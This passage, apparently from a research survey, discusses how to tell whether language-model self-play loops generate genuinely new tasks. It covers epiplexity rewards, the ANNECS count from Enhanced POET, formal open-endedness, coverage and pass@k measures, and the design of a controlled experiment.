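| Deduction | 146 | 156 | 149 | 157 | 45 | 45 | 152 | 152 | 160 |

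If the tasks are expanding, these numbers should stay high, or rise as the tasks grow richer. Instead they fluctuated, while the solver's reward rose on all three kinds of task, including from 0.15 to 0.94 on abduction. Liu and colleagues conclude that self-play without further mechanisms doesn't sustain learning.

However, the values in each row jump between two levels, with almost none in between. Induction is always either near 76,000 bits or above 458,000. Real changes in the tasks would probably be more gradual. The procedure may have chosen an early training pass in some iterations and a later one in others. If so, the jumps are weak evidence of changes in the tasks. Liu and colleagues note that few people have tested epiplexity as a metric.

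Even a precise estimate could miss recycling unless the learner starts from the current solver, because a fresh learner would learn as much from repeated tasks as from new ones.

### Rewarding a generator for epiplexity

If epiplexity is a good measure of useful data, rewarding a generator for it should produce a better learner. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tested this with two copies of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. One copy, the generator, writes text without any verifier, and the other, the learner, trains on it. The generator's reward is

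Σ [log₂ 1/P_before(x) − log₂ 1/P_after(x)],

summed over a store of all the text generated so far. It measures how much one round of training improves the learner's predictions of that text.

They compared this reward with two simpler ones and with a frozen generator. The first two result columns describe the generated text. Repetition is the share of four-token sequences that recur within a sample, and perplexity measures how unpredictable the text is under the original GPT-2. The last column is the learner's average score on seven language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark.

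| Generator | Repetition | Perplexity | Learner's GLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 1.6% | 63 | 76.0 |
| Rewarded for epiplexity | 0.7% | 58 | 76.7 |
| Rewarded for predictable text | 46.8% | 6 | 75.9 |
| Rewarded for learning on the current batch only | 0.2% | 170 | 76.3 |
| (Real text) | 3.4% | 25 | |

The reward for predictable text led to repetition, and the reward based on a single batch led towards noise. The epiplexity reward avoided both, which supports using a store of earlier text.

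The effect on the learner is much less clear. GPT-2 scored 73.9 without any generated text, and 2.0 points higher even when the generated text was highly repetitive. Training the generator for epiplexity added only 0.7 points over leaving it frozen, and Su and colleagues describe the differences between generators as small compared with the variation between runs. When both models started from random weights, the method made essentially no difference, which suggests that the useful structure came from GPT-2's original training.

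Su and colleagues also trained separate models on five collections of real text, such as scientific papers and computer code. Across the five, epiplexity had a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on other tasks. That is encouraging, but five collections are a small sample, and they differ in many ways besides epiplexity.

### Counting challenges created and solved

Researchers who work on *open-endedness*, the study of systems that keep inventing new things, faced the same measurement problem before language models wrote their own tasks. *Enhanced POET* (2020) describes a system that invents two-dimensional obstacle courses and trains simulated walkers to cross them. The paper introduces a running count called ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A course enters the count if it meets two conditions:

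- When the system creates the course, it is neither too easy nor too hard for the walkers produced so far in the run, including archived ones.
- The system eventually solves it.

The archive prevents the system from getting credit for a course that an earlier walker could cross but the current ones have forgotten.

In the original POET, the count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations, because the system could build courses from only a few kinds of obstacle. In the enhanced version, a neural network could generate terrain of any shape, and the count rose almost linearly for 60,000 iterations. It slowed slightly after 30,000, because harder courses took longer to solve.

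A similar count for a language model would test each new task on an archive of earlier solvers. The count should keep rising during expansion, but it could also keep rising during recycling if the loop produces more and more deeply nested arithmetic expressions. A flat count is more informative, because a loop that no longer creates and solves harder tasks is unlikely to be expanding.

*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) adds a third condition: a language model must rate the task as interesting compared with those already solved. This check might reject another long addition problem, but it could also accept a task that has a new story and requires no new skill.

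*Enhanced POET* measures novelty another way, without a judge. It treats two courses as different if they rank the walkers differently. For example, a walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy on flat ground but does best on courses with high stumps. Applied to self-play, this test should treat depth-6 and depth-7 expressions as similar, because the solvers that are best at one should be best at the other. But the test needs solvers with different strengths, and successive versions of one solver might rank by age on every task.

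### Novelty and learnability together

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, combine the two properties in a formal definition. An observer watches a system produce a sequence of items, such as tasks or solvers, and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error on item T after seeing the first t items. The system is *open-ended* for that observer if the sequence has both of these properties:

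- **Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is a later item T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). However much the observer has seen, something less predictable is still to come.
- **Learnability:** whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T). Seeing more of the sequence always makes later items easier to predict.

A television that shows random noise lacks novelty, because once an observer has learned the distribution of the noise, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If the television instead keeps switching to unrelated channels, it lacks learnability, because watching the earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

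To apply the definition to self-play, one could train a small model on the first t rounds and test it on each later round T. If the tasks were expanding, the error would rise for later test rounds and fall as the model trained on more rounds. If they were being recycled, the error would be low after a few rounds of training and about the same for every later round. If they were noise, the error would stay high however many rounds the model trained on. Learnable information gain compares only neighbouring rounds, so it doesn't measure whether more history helps.

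Both properties have to hold forever, which no experiment can establish, so Hughes and colleagues also define open-endedness over a limited period. Their example is AdA, a Google DeepMind agent that practised in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks. The novelty of its behaviour began to level off after about a month of training because of limits in the tasks and the agent's neural network.

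The result also depends on the observer and how error is measured. If error is measured in total bits, ever longer sums remain novel because they contain more digits. Hughes and colleagues add that open-endedness doesn't guarantee coverage. Self-play in Go kept producing strategies that surprised experts, yet researchers later found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero and that even amateurs could learn.

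### Testing the solver on outside problems

One direct test of whether the solver has gained anything useful is its coverage of a target set, the share of outside problems it has solved at least once, as with SGS in Lean. Measurements of the generated tasks can't establish this. If the loop is expanding, the solver should keep solving target problems that the starting solver couldn't, while if it is recycling, coverage should stay flat even though the loop keeps accepting tasks.

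Coverage can rise without any learning, because each round adds more attempts. An unchanged solver that gets a problem right once in 1,000 attempts has an 80% chance of solving it within 1,600. A fair comparison therefore gives the starting solver as many attempts as the trained one has had.

The choice of problems can also create an apparent gain. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, Schröder (2026) had Qwen3-4B write short Lua programs and predict their output. Programs whose output the model mispredicted at least once in four attempts went into a growing pool. Each round trained a new version from the base model on the whole pool, with the interpreter's outputs as the correct answers.

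Schröder first tested the results on 889 programs, selected because the base model had failed each of them four times. When retested on these, the base model got 12 right, and after one round of training the four runs got between 92 and 131. On a new set of 2,340 programs, selected without regard to the base model's answers, average accuracy rose only from 8.3% to 8.7% after one round. The first set had left out almost everything the base model could do, so it could show gains from training but almost no losses. Later rounds helped, and accuracy on the new set reached 16.7% after the third.

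A cumulative count also doesn't show losses. On the original exam, the third-round solvers answered 10% to 14% of the programs their predecessors had missed, but failed on 14% to 30% of those their predecessors had answered. Reporting current accuracy alongside coverage helps reveal these losses.

The 889 programs also came from only 25 templates. When Schröder counted each program separately, all four runs improved significantly in the third round, but after allowing for similarities within each template, the improvement was clear in only one or two runs. The number of different procedures in a target set matters more for detecting new computations than the number of problems.

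Pass@k at a large k is another useful measure, though what it proves is disputed. Expansion should raise it on problems that the starting solver couldn't solve. With recycling, pass@1 may rise while pass@k stays flat, and collapse lowers both. In Wang and colleagues' 15-round run, pass@8 fell from a peak of 75.4% to 55.6% at the end, though eight attempts are too few to show which problems the solver could still solve with more attempts.

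Zero successes in k attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true solve rate of up to about 3/k. A starting solver that fails a task 1,024 times could therefore still have a solve rate of 0.3%. If it later succeeds in 20 of 64 attempts, training has probably raised its solve rate at least a hundredfold. The task would count as newly solvable under a budget of 64 attempts, but perhaps not under one of 10,000.

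### What acceptance rates reveal

Every loop with a gate can record the share of proposals that pass it. In Schröder's runs, this share fell from 84–93% in the first round to 47–54% in the third. The solver may have improved at the kinds of program it writes, or the later programs may have been easier.

The acceptance rate also depends heavily on the gate's rule. A gate that accepts a program when the solver fails at least one of four attempts to predict its output does so with probability 1 − p⁴, where p is the solver's chance of success on each attempt. If the solver is right 84% of the time, the gate accepts the program about half the time, so a 50% acceptance rate is compatible with a fairly reliable solver.

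The rate can stay steady whether tasks are expanding or being recycled, because a proposer can keep it constant by making familiar tasks longer. A rate near zero, as in Pu and colleagues' loop, is a clearer warning, because the solver then has little new to practise on.

### A decisive experiment

Comparing several versions of the same loop would avoid many of these problems. Schröder's follow-up is a useful precedent. A solver trained once on 2,100 programs, all written by the original model, reached 14.6% on the fresh exam. The solvers from the three-round loop, which had trained on the same number of programs, reached 16.7%, but the difference was inconclusive. Schröder didn't test further training on a fixed set of programs, so it is also unclear how much the new programs mattered.

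A fuller experiment would take a solver partway through a run, copy it, and continue training under four conditions:

| Condition | Proposer | Tasks in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Trained proposer | Keeps learning | New |
| Frozen proposer | Stays as it was at the start | New |
| Replay | None | Earlier tasks |
| Outside tasks | None | New human-written problems of similar difficulty |

In the replay condition, the solver should write new solutions to the old tasks, so that the comparison tests the value of new tasks rather than new solutions. The outside tasks test whether the solver can still learn, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that it often can. When they added outside problems after their stopping rule ended self-play, the solver's average mathematics score rose from 53.55 to 55.67.

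Each condition should use the same total computation, including what goes into writing tasks, filtering them and training the proposer. If the total is 1,000 GPU-hours, a loop that uses 300 on its proposer has 700 left for everything else, while the replay condition can use nearly all 1,000 on the solver. A second comparison with equal numbers of solver updates would show whether the new tasks are better, ignoring the computation needed to produce them.

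The target set should stay hidden from the loop and from the people who choose its settings. Schröder designed each new series of runs after seeing results from the same exam, which can tailor a method to the exam even if the model never trains on it. The set should also have these features:

- It covers many different procedures, with several unfamiliar problems for each, so that a single memorised answer doesn't count.
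- It includes short and long problems for each procedure, to separate a new method from greater endurance.
- The limits on tokens and attempts are fixed in advance.
- The attempts used to select hard problems are separate from those used to measure the starting solver. Otherwise, problems that it failed by bad luck will look like later gains.

Several repetitions are necessary because training runs vary. If training had no effect and each run's result were equally likely to rise or fall, all four results in a set of four runs would rise 6.25% of the time. With five runs, all five would rise 3.1% of the time.

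A loop might also expand in an area that the target set doesn't cover. To check for this, one could adapt a test from *Enhanced POET*, which took courses from different stages of a run and trained new walkers on them directly, with as much computation as the system had used. Direct training solved some early courses but did far worse on later ones, which suggests that the intermediate courses were necessary. For a loop, one could similarly train the starting solver directly on tasks from the last rounds and test it on new examples of the same kinds.

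The outcomes would indicate the following:

| Measurement | Expansion | Recycling | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden targets | New tasks keep adding solved procedures after replay has levelled off | New tasks and replay level off at about the same point | Current accuracy falls below its starting level |
| Pass@k at large k | Rises | Stays flat, even if pass@1 rises | Falls along with pass@1 |
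| Tasks from the last rounds | The starting solver can't learn them directly with the same computation | The starting solver can already do them or learns them quickly | They cover few procedures or lack definite answers |

If the solver doesn't improve on the outside tasks either, the limit probably lies in the solver or its training method, and a better proposer won't help. If replay also causes collapse, the new tasks aren't the main cause.

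If both proposers outperform replay by the same amount, new tasks help, but the proposer doesn't need to improve along with the solver. If the trained proposer's lead over the other grows from round to round, its own learning is helping to sustain the expansion.
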